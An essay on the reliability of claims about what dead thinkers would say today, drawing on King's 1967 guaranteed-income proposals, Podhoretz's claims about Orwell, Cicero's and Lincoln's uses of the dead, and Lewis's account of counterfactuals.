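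The two men were closer than this contrast suggests. With J. B. Schneewind they edited the 1984 volume that contains Rorty's essay. *The Intellectual History of Europe* (2012) reproduces a passage from its introduction that imagines a history in a thousand volumes and a gathering of resurrected thinkers who read it. In an ideal history, all of them would endorse the account of themselves as "at least reasonably accurate and sympathetic". Claimants could put their premises through a smaller version of this test. Orwell, who reviewed *Mein Kampf*, would surely have objected to Podhoretz's remark that Nazism did not much interest him. (That is an extrapolation too, though an easy one.)

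Skinner also had a broader objection that does apply to extrapolated endorsements. He held that there are no perennial problems in philosophy, only particular people's answers to their own questions. He therefore thought that demanding solutions to our problems from past thinkers is "something like a moral error", and that we should do our own thinking. Lamb points out in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* that Skinner still held this view when he revised his essays in 2002.

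Lamb's reply uses Skinner's own method. Skinner wants readers to recover what an author was trying to do by writing, and some authors were trying to say something that would hold beyond their own time. If Hobbes meant his account of freedom to apply to people everywhere, a historian who reads it only as a move in the English politics of the 1650s has got his intention wrong. This is a good answer for thinkers who argued in general terms, but it helps less with remarks about the week's events, like the many Orwell made as a columnist.

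The gap Skinner worried about also varies by case. Marsilius lived in a different political world from the American founders. King died in 1968 in a country that had the same Congress and currency as the United States of 2026, and he used the words *unemployment* and *income* much as people do now. His opinion of a present-day welfare proposal may be uncertain, but he had the concepts needed to form one.

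### King and the guaranteed income

King called for a guaranteed income at least three times in 1967. At Stanford he asked for "a guaranteed minimum income for all people and for all families" and said the civil rights movement should begin to organize for it. He made the case more fully in a book published that year, which the Seattle Times excerpted as *Where We Are Going* (1967). In August he called for it again in *Where do we go from here?* (1967), an address to the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which he led.

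King also gave reasons for a guaranteed income. He argued that earlier programmes had tried to end poverty indirectly, by first fixing housing, schooling or family life, and had done none of it properly. Discrimination and "dislocations in the market operation of our economy" forced people into idleness against their will, he said, and economic growth never removed all poverty. He also argued that the poor needed money to spend because industry could now make more goods than they could afford to buy. He expected a secure income to give people more dignity and reduce quarrels between husbands and wives. He said the income had to be pegged to society's median income, since a guarantee at the bottom would only preserve poverty, and had to rise automatically with total national income.

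In January 2026, for Martin Luther King Jr. Day, two political scientists connected this record with artificial intelligence. Williams and Bloeser (2026), in *Martin Luther King Jr. was ahead of his time*, call King an early advocate of universal basic income, partly "out of growing concern for how automation might displace workers". Near the end they write that AI now threatens jobs, which has increased calls for a basic income, and then return to what King knew and what his legacy teaches. They never say that King would have wanted a basic income as a response to AI, but many readers will infer it from the order of the paragraphs. Truthdig also published the article, as *Martin Luther King Jr. Was Ahead of the Curve* (2026), so the two versions present only one argument.

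Written out in full, the argument would go like this:

1. King supported a guaranteed income for everyone.
2. One of his reasons was that dislocations in the market put people out of work against their will.
3. AI is putting people out of work, or soon will.
4. Losing a job to AI is a dislocation of the kind King meant.
5. Nothing that happened after 1967 would have changed King's mind.
6. So King would have supported a guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs to AI.

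The first two steps come from the record, and anyone can check them. The third is a claim about the present, on which King has no authority. The extrapolation begins at the fourth step and is small at first. King cared that people were idle through no fault of their own, and his argument applies whether the cause is a factory closing or a computer program. He even asked for new forms of work for people "for whom traditional jobs are not available".

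The fifth step is riskier. King expected a guaranteed income to make marriages calmer. Researchers studying trials in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s reported that guaranteed payments led to more marital breakups, though later analysts disputed the finding. King might have dismissed the result or changed the proposal because of it. But the marriage argument was one of several, and the others don't depend on it, so the conclusion is still very likely to be true.

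Williams and Bloeser's wording goes somewhat further than this. They define universal basic income as cash payments to all citizens, but King probably meant a floor under the incomes of the poor. He cited the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's estimate that a guaranteed income would cost about $20 billion a year. Divided among the roughly 200 million Americans of 1967, that is $100 each, which nobody could have lived on. Divided among the forty million poor people King mentioned in August, it is $500 each, or $2,000 for a family of four. The figure makes sense only for a floor. King's phrase "for all people" fits this reading well enough, because a guarantee can protect everybody while paying only those who fall below it.

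King worried about machines replacing workers, and editors at Stanford's King Institute note that he raised the subject with the Transport Workers Union in October 1961. But he doesn't mention automation when he argues for a guaranteed income in the 1967 book or the August address, and Williams and Bloeser quote no passage in which he gives it as a reason. They may well be right about his motive, but for now their claim is an interpretation.

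Claims that go beyond the sixth step quickly lose support. Someone who claims that King would have preferred cash to a programme of public jobs can cite his statement that "We must create full employment or we must create incomes", but a supporter of public jobs can cite it too. King may also have wanted the public to own the data centres, since he told the August audience that they must begin to ask "Who owns the oil?" But he didn't answer that question in the speech, so a claimant has no answer to extend.

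Williams and Bloeser make better use of King when they test one of his ideas. King wanted poor white and poor black Americans to campaign together for a guaranteed income. One of the pair co-wrote a study that analysed three surveys, and in two of these most white respondents supported a basic income. White people with low incomes tended to support it even when they scored high on a scale of racial resentment. Because the surveys provide the evidence for King's hypothesis, the argument doesn't rely on his authority. The article does overstate his confidence, however. It refers to King's "intuition" that poorer whites would support the policy, but in the book he wrote that he hoped for a coalition and expected fierce opposition.

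### Conditions for a sound extrapolation

The King example works better than Podhoretz's, and comparing them suggests what a claimant should be able to show.

The thinker must have judged many questions like the new one, preferably on separate occasions. King's record is good on this point, but it has less independent evidence than it seems to, because much of the August address repeats the book nearly word for word and all three texts date from 1967. They show that he meant what he said that year, but not how long he would have kept saying it.

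The thinker must also have given reasons. If King had only said he favoured a guaranteed income, nobody could tell whether he would extend it to people displaced by AI, because nobody would know what he thought it was for. Reasons also suggest what might have changed his mind, as the argument about marriage does.

The new question also has to be close to ones the thinker addressed. The number of years between them is a poor measure of closeness. The articles about AI came almost six decades after King's proposal, and Podhoretz's essay came thirty-three years after Orwell's death, yet King's case is at least as close because he was writing about unemployment through no fault of the worker. Orwell did once face a question like Podhoretz's. In November 1945 the Duchess of Atholl invited him to speak for the League for European Freedom, which opposed Soviet control of eastern Europe. He declined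 to associate himself with an essentially Conservative body, and wrote that he belonged to the Left and had to work inside it, much as he hated Russian totalitarianism. Podhoretz's conclusion is right only if Orwell would have reversed that decision.

A claimant should look for passages that count against the claim. Skinner complained that interpreters assume a great thinker must have been consistent, and so explain away whatever doesn't fit. Locke is famous as a liberal, but his early works defend a markedly authoritarian position, and Skinner remarks that the young Locke would have repudiated the older Locke's views. Anyone who says Locke would have agreed must therefore specify whether they mean the younger or the older Locke. In the passage that matters most for King's case, King offers full employment as an alternative to guaranteed incomes. This refutes the strong claim that he would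 have chosen cash over jobs, but not the main claim.

Finally, claimants should state how confident they are and where the extrapolation starts. Rorty asked writers to know that they were being anachronistic. That is enough in a book like Strawson's, whose readers are mostly philosophers and know it too, but newspaper readers may not know, so the writer has to tell them. Podhoretz declared himself convinced, whereas a careful version of the King claim might read: "King supported a guaranteed income in 1967 for people whom the market left without work. He would very probably have wanted it for people who lose their jobs to AI, though he might have wanted public jobs as well." This is less stirring than "King was ahead of his time", but it gives critics a definite claim to dispute.

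If a claim meets all these conditions, the thinker would probably have agreed, but may still have been wrong. King had thought hard about what a rich country owes to people who can't find work, and his opinion on that deserves respect. But he had no special knowledge of how a guaranteed income would affect wages or prices, so even a perfect extrapolation of his views can't provide any.

### Using the record to refute a claim

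The record is strongest as evidence against a claim about a thinker. For example, we can use King's August address to reject two claims about him without guessing what he would think today. The first is that his support for a guaranteed income shows he was a Marxist. In the address, King said that his inspiration did not come from Marx, Engels, Lenin or Trotsky, and he rejected Marx's materialism outright. He had a motive to say so, since his enemies regularly called him a communist, but he also gave philosophical reasons. The second claim is that he supported an unrestrained free market, but he went on to say that "Capitalism forgets that life is social".

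King also addressed the objection that a guaranteed income destroys initiative. In the book, he attributed this objection to an earlier time when people took poverty as a sign of laziness, and explained why he thought they had been wrong. Anyone who says that King would have opposed such payments for the sake of self-reliance therefore has to explain why he would have accepted an argument he had already rejected.

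The claimant can still say that the thinker would have changed his mind, as Podhoretz did with Orwell's socialism. An old quotation can't refute this, because people do change their minds, as Locke did. But the claimant now needs evidence that the thinker's views were shifting, such as late doubts or new friends whose arguments he had begun to repeat. The person making the correction also has to avoid claiming too much, since showing that King rejected Marxism doesn't show which party he would vote for.

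A thinker's writings can also be used to correct claims made by sympathizers. History News Network's *Looking for King's Legacy?* says that the people who launched local guaranteed-income trials "are realizing King's vision". King wanted a national guarantee tied to the median income, and in the book he dismissed earlier housing measures as "piecemeal and pygmy". Supporters can reasonably call the trials a step towards what he wanted, but a trial for a limited number of residents is not yet a national guarantee.

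Even King's daughter Bernice can be corrected on this point. In an interview with the Economic Security Project, an organisation that supports guaranteed-income trials, she correctly recalled that he wanted to peg the payment to the median income, but then said he wanted it to rise with inflation. In fact he wrote that it should rise with the nation's total income. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and national income by 5 per cent, a payment linked to prices will lose about a third of its value relative to national income in twenty years. King had warned against that kind of decline.

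## The case that naming the dead is an appeal to those who revere them

The sceptic and the defender of extrapolation disagree about how much "King would have supported this" is worth as evidence. On a third view, many people who say such things are appealing to those who revere the dead person, not offering evidence. When a boy steals from a shop and his grandmother says that his grandfather would be ashamed of him, she is reminding him that he belongs to a family that doesn't steal. She isn't citing an authority on theft, since the boy already knows that stealing is wrong.

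A speaker can do the same with a party, church or nation that shares a hero, by telling its members what their own loyalty requires. Most of Walton's questions about expert opinion are then irrelevant, because a speaker can remind King's admirers what he stood for whether or not he was an expert on wages.

### Raising the dead in a Roman court

Ancient teachers of oratory called speaking in another's voice *prosopopoeia*, usually translated as "impersonation". In *Institutio Oratoria*, a Roman manual of the first century AD, Quintilian says that orators may even "bring down the gods from heaven and raise the dead" (H. E. Butler's 1920 translation). He lists advice, reproach, complaint, praise and pity as things such figures may utter, but not testimony.

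One of his favourite examples comes from Cicero's *Pro Caelio*, a defence speech of 56 BC. Two of the charges against Marcus Caelius, a young politician, depended on Clodia, an aristocratic widow. The prosecutors said he had borrowed gold from her and later tried to poison her. Cicero, who was on bad terms with Clodia and her brother Clodius, asked whether she would like him to deal with her severely or in a more modern manner. To be severe, he called up her ancestor Appius Claudius Caecus, the statesman who had built the Appian Way and Rome's first aqueduct, joking that Appius would be the least distressed of her forefathers because he was blind and wouldn't have to look at her.

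Cicero's Appius reminds Clodia of five generations of consuls and of the family's virtuous women. He asks why she was friendly enough with Caelius to lend him gold, and then unfriendly enough to fear he would poison her. He demands to know whether he built the Appian Way so that she could ride up and down it with other women's husbands.

This would have sounded like an enemy's abuse if Cicero had said it in his own voice. He said himself that the old man would do the scolding for him and keep Clodia from getting angry with him. Attributing the words to Appius made them a family matter, and Clodia could hardly reject the standards of the ancestors to whom she owed her rank. The speech also helped the defence because its questions about gold and poison suggested a love affair that had ended badly, which gave Clodia a motive to accuse Caelius, though the jurors could have inferred that without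 Appius.

No juror can have thought that Appius was testifying, since he had been dead for more than two hundred years. Cicero introduced the speech as roughly what Appius would say, and afterwards told Clodia that he was no longer speaking "through the mouth of another". He also worried aloud that so stern a man might turn on Caelius next. Then he impersonated her brother, who was alive, and had him give the opposite advice, telling her to forget Caelius and find someone else among the young men who swam near her gardens. The trial fell during a festival with theatrical shows, and Worlds of Roman Women's *Notes to Cicero, Pro Caelio 33-34* describes the impersonation as playful and in keeping with the occasion. Educated Romans also knew the convention. In his *Topica*, a short guide to finding arguments, Cicero includes raising the dead among the liberties that orators and philosophers may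 take.

Quintilian also discusses false statements of fact, and advises pleaders to invent only what nobody can check, for instance by attributing words to a dead man, who can't contradict them. Unlike Cicero, a pleader who does this wants the judge to believe that the man really spoke.

A device that deceives nobody can still have a strong effect. Quintilian mentions Appius again when he describes the grandest style of oratory, in which the speaker moves the judge from one emotion to the next until the judge is "no longer asking merely for instruction". Jurors who laughed at Clodia may have paid less attention to whether Caelius had bought any poison. They acquitted Caelius, but he had other advocates, and nobody can say how much invoking Appius helped.

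### Pressing people with their own principles

Locke's list of arguments, from which the sceptic took the appeal to shame, also includes one that fits the third view. He defines the *argumentum ad hominem* as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The phrase now usually means a personal attack. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces the older meaning back to Aristotle, who distinguished absolute proof from proof relative to a particular person. Galileo used the term for arguments whose premises the opponent accepts and the arguer does not. The logician Isaac Watts described such an argument as an address to "our professed principles", whether true or false.

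With a revered figure X and a conclusion C, it runs like this:

1. You follow X.
2. X's principles imply C.
3. So you should accept C or stop following X.

An atheist who wants a Christian neighbour to forgive a debt can cite the Sermon on the Mount without believing it. If the neighbour isn't a Christian either, the citation gives him no reason to forgive the debt. Hitchcock considers this form of argument perfectly legitimate but "of limited probative value", which seems right, because it can show that people's beliefs conflict but not which of them to give up.

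The listener also has more choices than the third line suggests. Hitchcock points out that they can challenge the inference, as well as accept the conclusion or withdraw a concession. People seldom accept everything a hero believed. Someone can admire King for the Montgomery bus boycott and reject his proposal for a guaranteed income, unless the principle they admire in the first case also commits them to the second. The first premise should be that the listener accepts the particular principle from which C follows. An abbot who cites Benedict's rule to a Benedictine monk has a strong argument because the monk has vowed to live by it, whereas a reader who enjoyed *Animal Farm* has made no such promise to follow Orwell.

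Podhoretz could still have used a modest version of this argument. Left-wing readers who quoted Orwell on the lies of right-wing governments had some obligation to condemn Soviet lies too, or to explain the difference. But admiring Orwell didn't commit them to the neoconservatives' whole programme.

### Lincoln and the thirty-nine signers

In his *Address at Cooper Union*, given in New York in February 1860, Lincoln turned an opponent's reverence for the dead against him. The Democratic senator Stephen Douglas held that the federal government had no power to control slavery in the federal territories, and he had said that "our fathers", the men who framed the government, understood that question even better than the present generation. Lincoln said he fully endorsed the remark about the fathers, and then examined what they had done.

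Lincoln searched the records of Congress for the votes of the Constitution's thirty-nine signers. He reported that twenty-three had acted on whether the federal government could control slavery in the federal territories, and that twenty-one of those had acted as if it could. Since twenty-one is a majority of thirty-nine, Douglas had to give up either his view of the Constitution or his praise of the signers' understanding.

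The other sixteen had left no record on the point. Lincoln extrapolated that they would "probably" have acted like the rest, because they included well-known opponents of slavery such as Benjamin Franklin and Alexander Hamilton. He labelled this a guess and didn't need it for his majority.

However, Lincoln relied on more extrapolation than he admitted. By his own account, thirteen of the twenty-one signers count only because they sat in a Congress that passed a relevant law without a recorded vote. He reasoned that they would have objected if they had thought it unconstitutional. That reasoning is fair, but without those thirteen he has only eight signers, which is not a majority. He also says only that Jonathan Dayton *probably* voted for the law of 1804, yet later counts him among the twenty-one who "certainly" held the view.

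Lincoln denied that "we are bound to follow implicitly in whatever our fathers did", since that would mean rejecting all progress. He said that anyone who thought the Constitution barred federal control could argue for that openly, but had no right to tell people with less time to study history that the founders had agreed. His argument was strong against Douglas because Douglas had conceded so much. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who had publicly burned a copy of the Constitution in 1854, could have accepted Lincoln's whole count without taking it as a reason to limit slavery.

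### Getting right with Lincoln

Within a few years American politicians were treating Lincoln as he had treated the signers. The historian David Herbert Donald's *Getting Right with Lincoln* (1956) describes eighty years of politicians competing to claim Lincoln's name. *Harper's* had printed the essay in April 1951. Donald took the title from Everett Dirksen, a congressman who told fellow Republicans that a politician's first task was "to get right with" Lincoln.

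Many of Lincoln's associates had thought little of him while he lived, but public grief after his murder in 1865 made his name valuable. President Andrew Johnson offered the defeated South lenient terms and cited Lincoln's actions as precedents. Radical Republicans in Congress, who wanted votes for freed slaves, invoked Lincoln against Johnson. Donald quotes a party worker in Lexington, South Carolina, who reported in 1867 that the Republicans had secretly printed ballots bearing Lincoln's face and that no black voter "dared refuse it". Those voters had good reasons to back the party of black suffrage, though "dared" suggests that some also felt pressure. The Republicans used the portrait to show voters which side was theirs, not as evidence about policy.

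For decades afterwards Republicans treated Lincoln as belonging to their party. Donald says they were sure he would have favoured high tariffs and the annexation of the Philippines, and opposed the income tax and the League of Nations. Democrats largely respected the claim. Grover Cleveland, a Democratic president, avoided stopping in Lincoln's home town of Springfield in 1887 because he regarded the Lincoln shrines as Republican ground. But in the 1930s Franklin Roosevelt named Lincoln as a father of the New Deal, and defended his plan to enlarge the Supreme Court by noting that Lincoln had added justices too. The American Communist Party held Lincoln-Lenin rallies. By 1948 Southern segregationists, Henry Wallace's Progressives, Republicans and Democrats were all claiming Lincoln, and President Truman said that Lincoln would be a Democrat if he were alive.

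This history supports the third view as a description. Lincoln died more than thirty years before the United States annexed the Philippines, so hardly anybody can have cited him as an expert on them. Politicians claimed him to show that they belonged to the same nation as their voters, and a party that couldn't claim him seemed slightly foreign.

If every party tells Lincoln's admirers that loyalty requires them to vote for it, at most one can be right, and admirers have to study the record to find out which. Donald suspected that the record often wouldn't help. He attributed Lincoln's popularity to an "essential ambiguity" and remarked that nobody asks what Charles Sumner, a leading Radical, would do today, because it is easy to find out. So the figures politicians find easiest to claim may be those whose principles imply least about the question at hand. Donald goes too far when he says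 that people can cite Lincoln on all sides of all questions, since nobody could honestly cite him in support of secession or letting slavery spread. But Senator George Norris may have given the best answer about the Depression when he said that Lincoln would be just like him and "wouldn't know what the hell to do", according to The New York Review of Books.

### Whether the extrapolation still has to be accurate

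A speaker who isn't offering evidence still needs to be accurate about what the dead person thought. If X's principles don't imply C, loyalty to X doesn't require C, and a speaker who claims it does misleads X's followers about their own commitments. Quintilian wanted accuracy even in openly fictional speeches. He considered impersonation "the most difficult of tasks" and thought a speech that didn't suit its supposed speaker as faulty as one that didn't suit its subject. Cicero met this standard easily, since a stern Roman censor would very likely have disliked a descendant's affairs.

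The third view does change what has to be accurate. A principle can imply a conclusion that its author would have rejected. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he owned slaves all his adult life. Someone who asks Jefferson's admirers to support racial equality can rely on that sentence without predicting what Jefferson would have thought. Saying that he would have agreed adds a doubtful claim to a good argument.

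At Cooper Union, Lincoln distinguished between what the founders believed and what their principles might imply. He allowed that a man might sincerely believe the founders' principles should have led them to Douglas's view of the Constitution, although they had not reached it. Lincoln thought such a man was right to say so, but should also admit to thinking that "he understands their principles better than they did themselves".

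Rich Lowry, the editor of *National Review*, came close to this in a 2013 book that urged Republicans to learn from Lincoln. Bicknell (2013), in *An Honest Appraisal of Abe Lincoln by a Conservative*, a review for Roll Call, writes that Lowry drew broad principles from Lincoln, such as embracing what is new, and then filled in details with his own policies, "without presuming that Lincoln would have necessarily endorsed any of them". Readers who admire Lincoln can accept the principles and argue about the policies, and Lowry's argument is no weaker for leaving out Lincoln's endorsement.

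### From "you are committed to this" to "this is right"

The logician Richard Whately wrote in 1826 that an *ad hominem* argument becomes a fallacy when someone presents it as proving its conclusion absolutely, rather than as showing what a particular opponent is bound to admit. Hitchcock agrees that this is a mistake but doubts that people make it often enough to call it a fallacy.

People who invoke revered figures probably do often claim that everyone should listen to them, not only their admirers. In the election campaign of 1868, Edwin Stanton, who had been Lincoln's secretary of war, read the Gettysburg Address to Pennsylvania crowds on behalf of Ulysses S. Grant. Donald reports that Stanton then told them in tears that this was "the voice of God speaking through the lips of Abraham Lincoln". He asked whether Lincoln had died in vain and had the audience raise their hands and swear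 an oath. The question about Lincoln's death appealed to loyalty, so a listener who cared nothing for Lincoln could ignore it. But the claim that God was speaking through Lincoln gave everyone a reason to listen, including Democrats.

Lincoln made a milder version of the same move. After holding Douglas to his praise of the founders, he asked the country to treat slavery once again as the founders had, as "an evil not to be extended". This was consistent because he shared the premise. If a speaker and audience both accept X's principles, and those principles do imply C, they are entitled to conclude that C is true. But their confidence in C can be no better founded than their confidence in the principles, and if they accept those only because they revere X, the sceptic's objections to authority apply again.

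Reverence also makes the appeal hard to reject. In theory, Stanton's listeners could have decided that Lincoln was wrong, or that Grant was not his heir. But at a rally, among neighbours with their hands raised, either would have felt like a betrayal, so the appeal to their principles also became an appeal to shame. Wendell Willkie, the Republican who ran against Roosevelt in 1940, wanted both sides to stop invoking national heroes, because what mattered was what he and Roosevelt believed. According to Donald, most Republicans were unwilling to give Lincoln up.

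## Whether there is a fact about what a dead thinker would now think

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine considers a pair of sentences, which he credits more or less to Nelson Goodman, about Caesar commanding in a modern war. In one, Caesar would use the atom bomb, and in the other, catapults. The first keeps Caesar's ruthlessness but gives him modern weapons, while the second limits him to the weapons he knew. Quine thought we are more likely to hear the first, but only because it better suits the kind of lesson a speaker would want to teach.

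If claims about Orwell are like this, Podhoretz and his critics may have been arguing over a question with no answer. That would be a serious problem for defenders of extrapolation, since a prediction can't count as evidence if nothing could make it right or wrong.

### Lewis and the nearest possible worlds

Quine considers two claims about what Caesar would have done if he had commanded in Korea. One is that he would have used the atom bomb, and the other is that he would have used catapults. The philosopher David Lewis agrees with Quine that context matters here, and writes in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that "It is right to say either, though not to say both together." Counterfactuals are vague, and context settles some of the vagueness.

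Lewis's account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more like the actual world, overall, than any world where A holds and C doesn't. To test the claim that there would have been a nuclear holocaust if Nixon had pressed the button, we imagine him pressing it with as little else changed as possible, and ask whether the missiles fly. We can ignore worlds where the missiles carry confetti, because his pressing the button doesn't require that change.

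Which possible worlds count as most similar to ours depends on the conversation. If people are discussing the characters of generals, then in the nearest worlds Caesar is still ruthless but knows about the atomic bomb. If they are discussing how training limits commanders, he still thinks in terms of the weapons he trained with, such as catapults. So anyone who says what Caesar would have done has to state, or let us guess, what to hold fixed.

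When we ask what would happen if things were different, we normally hold the past fixed. In an example Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. Someone may object that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks listeners can accept this briefly but soon go back to treating the quarrel as settled. The same applies to a dead thinker's record, so anyone who claims that Orwell would have been a conservative in 1983 has to start from the fact that he turned down the Duchess of Atholl in 1945.

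Lewis also ranks the kinds of similarity that usually matter. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching actual history exactly for as long as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance after the two histories diverge counts for little or nothing. Lewis doesn't discuss dead writers, but his ranking applies to them. Orwell died of a lung haemorrhage in January 1950. To have him alive in 1983, we can suppose that a blood vessel held, which is a tiny change, or we can keep history as it was until 1983 and have him reappear in a London street, which would take an enormous miracle. The ranking favours the first change, even though it gives up thirty-three years of matching history. So on its most ordinary reading, "if Orwell were alive today" is about a man of seventy-nine who has lived through Suez and Vietnam.

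However, the vessel could have held in many slightly different ways, and small differences grow. Lewis imagines a world where Nixon's memoirs are a little more sanctimonious, and a few of their millions of readers make different decisions at crucial moments as a result. If Orwell had survived, he might have met different people or taken a different job depending on the week he left hospital. If he supports disarmament in some of the nearest worlds and opposes it in others, then on Lewis's account it is false both that he would have supported it and that he would have opposed it. Learning more about Orwell, even from a lost diary, wouldn't make either claim true.

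### Three Orwells and the bomb

Podhoretz claimed, among other things, that Orwell would have opposed the Labour Party's policy that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. According to Simon Courtauld in *The Spectator* (1983), Podhoretz relied mainly on a 1942 letter in which Orwell called pacifism "objectively pro-fascist" and wrote that despotic governments can stand moral force "till the cows come home". Courtauld replied that Orwell was arguing with particular pacifists in the middle of a war, and that nuclear weapons raise a question of a different scale. Orwell also partly retracted what he had written in the letter. In his *Tribune* column in December 1944, he admitted having used the "objectively" argument himself and called it dishonest, though he did not become a pacifist.

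People who ask what Orwell would have said about disarmament may mean any of three Orwells. The first is Orwell as he was when he died in January 1950, brought to 1983 unchanged. The second lived until 1983 and kept changing. The third knows all the relevant facts and reasons well about them.

Orwell left a fair amount of evidence about what he would think if his views had not changed. In August 1945, when some people in Britain wanted to give Russia the secret of the atomic bomb, Orwell (1945) told American readers that this was "carrying trustfulness a bit far". Two months later, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, he argued that expensive weapons such as tanks and bombers strengthen states against their people, whereas a rifle "gives claws to the weak". He thought the great powers would most likely agree tacitly not to use the bomb on one another and continue to rule the world between them, in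 a "peace that is no peace". In *Toward European Unity* (1947), he called a preventive American attack on Russia a crime that would solve nothing.

Orwell distrusted Stalin and also hated the bomb. On a single page of *Reflections on Gandhi* (1949), he says that pacifism applied to foreign politics either stops being pacifist or becomes appeasement, and then that it is "at least thinkable that the way out lies through non-violence". He would probably have opposed disarming first. But that page suggests he was still making up his mind a year before he died. If he was, there may be no definite answer about what even an Orwell whose views had never changed would think.

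It is also hard to ask what Orwell would now think without changing him. He died in 1950, and Britain didn't test an atomic bomb until 1952, so he would have to learn that Britain had the bomb before he could have a view on giving it up. RealClearBooks' *What Would George Orwell Think of Us?* (2019) starts with an Orwell who was frozen in his last days and revives in 2019. Within a paragraph he is weighing the evidence on central planning, and he "would be forced to conclude" that it never worked. By then he knows things he didn't know when he was frozen, and the writer has chosen which things.

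An Orwell who had lived on is much harder to predict. Armstrong traces the stages of his politics to his experiences: police work in Burma, years among the poor, and the communist purge in Spain. He came back from Spain saying that even the mildest democracy was liable to turn fascist under pressure. But by 1941 Britain had come under pressure without turning fascist, and he thought its democracy was worth defending. If experience changed his views this much, his opinions in 1983 would depend on thirty-three years of experiences he never had.

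We can at least look at what happened to people who had some of the same starting points. Bertrand Russell said in 1947 that Moscow would very probably give way if the rest of the world insisted, to the point of war, on international control of atomic energy. According to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, Russia's first atomic test in 1949 changed his outlook, though his anti-communism took much longer to soften. He launched the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1958, according to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*. CND's *60 Faces Bertrand Russell* calls him its first and only president, and he went to prison for the cause at almost ninety.

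Russell had opposed the First World War, so he may have been readier than Orwell to march. Two men from *Tribune*, the left-wing weekly where Orwell was literary editor, are closer comparisons. Michael Foot opposed pacifism during the war, as Courtauld points out, but by 1983 he was leading the Labour Party on a promise to disarm. Aneurin Bevan, who edited the paper in Orwell's time there, told Labour's conference in 1957 that giving up the bomb alone would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber", and he and Foot fell out over it. A prediction made in 1950 from the politics they shared would have been wrong about one of them.

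The well-informed Orwell also raises a problem, because someone has to choose when his information stops. In March 1983 he would know about hydrogen bombs, the Cuban missile crisis and almost four decades without a nuclear war. If he knew what people know now, he would also know that the Soviet Union fell without a nuclear war, and that in September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether a computer warning of American missiles was false. Supporters of deterrence can cite the Soviet collapse, and supporters of disarmament can cite Petrov. Even with all the facts, someone still has to weigh a small chance of destroying civilisation against a larger chance of giving way to Moscow, and Orwell never said how he would do that.

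### Whether the informed thinker is still the same judge

Philosophers have developed the idea of a fully informed self mostly to answer another question, what is good for a person. People often want things only because they are ignorant. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines being thirsty and then learning that the glass contains poison, or wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney. In both cases, the information seems to improve the desire.

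Full-information accounts extend this to a whole life. Norlin (1995) summarises them roughly as holding that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the various ways her life might go. Peter Railton's refinement, as Shemmer (2011) formulates it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, is that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The refinement is needed because the two selves have different needs. My informed self knows every street in Rome and has no use for a map, but would still want me to want one.

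Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business. Either choice would in time make us different people, with different loves and pains, who had come to value some of what that life contained. An adviser who fully grasped all these lives might no longer care about what we care about, and Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. According to Beaulieu's summary in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati concludes that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority for us.

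In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) attacks the idea of the adviser more directly and calls the whole approach unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he says that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a nun's life may satisfy her partly because she has never seriously wanted another. An adviser who vividly remembers being a banker and a sculptor can't know convent life as the nun does. If the adviser forgets those other lives in order to know it, she can no longer compare the three.

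Philosophers disagree about whether these objections succeed. Beaulieu replies that the account can include people's ideals, such as the kind of person they hope to become, among their existing motivations, so the informed self need not lack those ideals. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* argues that philosophers and economists may still rely on particular versions of the approach.

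Orwell's case differs because disarmament isn't a question about what was good for Orwell. Full-information theorists typically believe that the way a person would respond if fully informed *makes* something good for that person. A passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Against Utilitarianism* contrasts this with the idea that the response only tracks an independent truth. Nobody thinks Orwell's approval could make a defence policy right, so his informed opinion could only track whether it was. We therefore need some reason to think that an informed Orwell would judge such questions well, but we only have a record of the judgments he made without that information.

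Sobel's point about limitations then applies to judgment as well as to well-being. When Orwell wrote *You and the Atom Bomb*, he thought it likely that he and his readers would be blown to pieces within five years, and he distrusted official reassurance because he had seen newspapers lie about battles he knew at first hand. Someone who had read every archive in Washington and Moscow would have neither that fear nor any need for that distrust. That person might well be wiser about disarmament, but we couldn't tell from Orwell's essays how they would judge it.

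### What correction costs

Suppose a claimant corrects the Orwell of 1950 one belief at a time. The world war he expected within a few years didn't come, the three great powers never sealed themselves off as he thought they would, and central planning disappointed the people who tried it. Each correction may be fair, but each brings Orwell closer to the claimant's own views, because the claimant decides which facts Orwell learns and what he concludes from them. The philosophers Rorty describes had the same freedom when they re-educated Plato.

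A claimant might also correct Orwell's reasoning and values. If there is a right answer about disarmament that any perfectly informed, reasonable and decent person would reach, the corrected Orwell would reach it, but so would a corrected Stalin. The more a claimant corrects the thinker, the less the verdict depends on anything people revered the thinker for.

Some corrections to a dead thinker's knowledge undermine the value of his imagined opinion more than others. A doctor who hears a new test result is still the same doctor, and her opinion is worth more than it was before. Telling Orwell the date of a treaty is just as harmless. But his admirers value him largely for noticing things that his own side preferred not to see, and when a claimant picks out the important facts about 1983 for him, the claimant does that noticing instead of Orwell.

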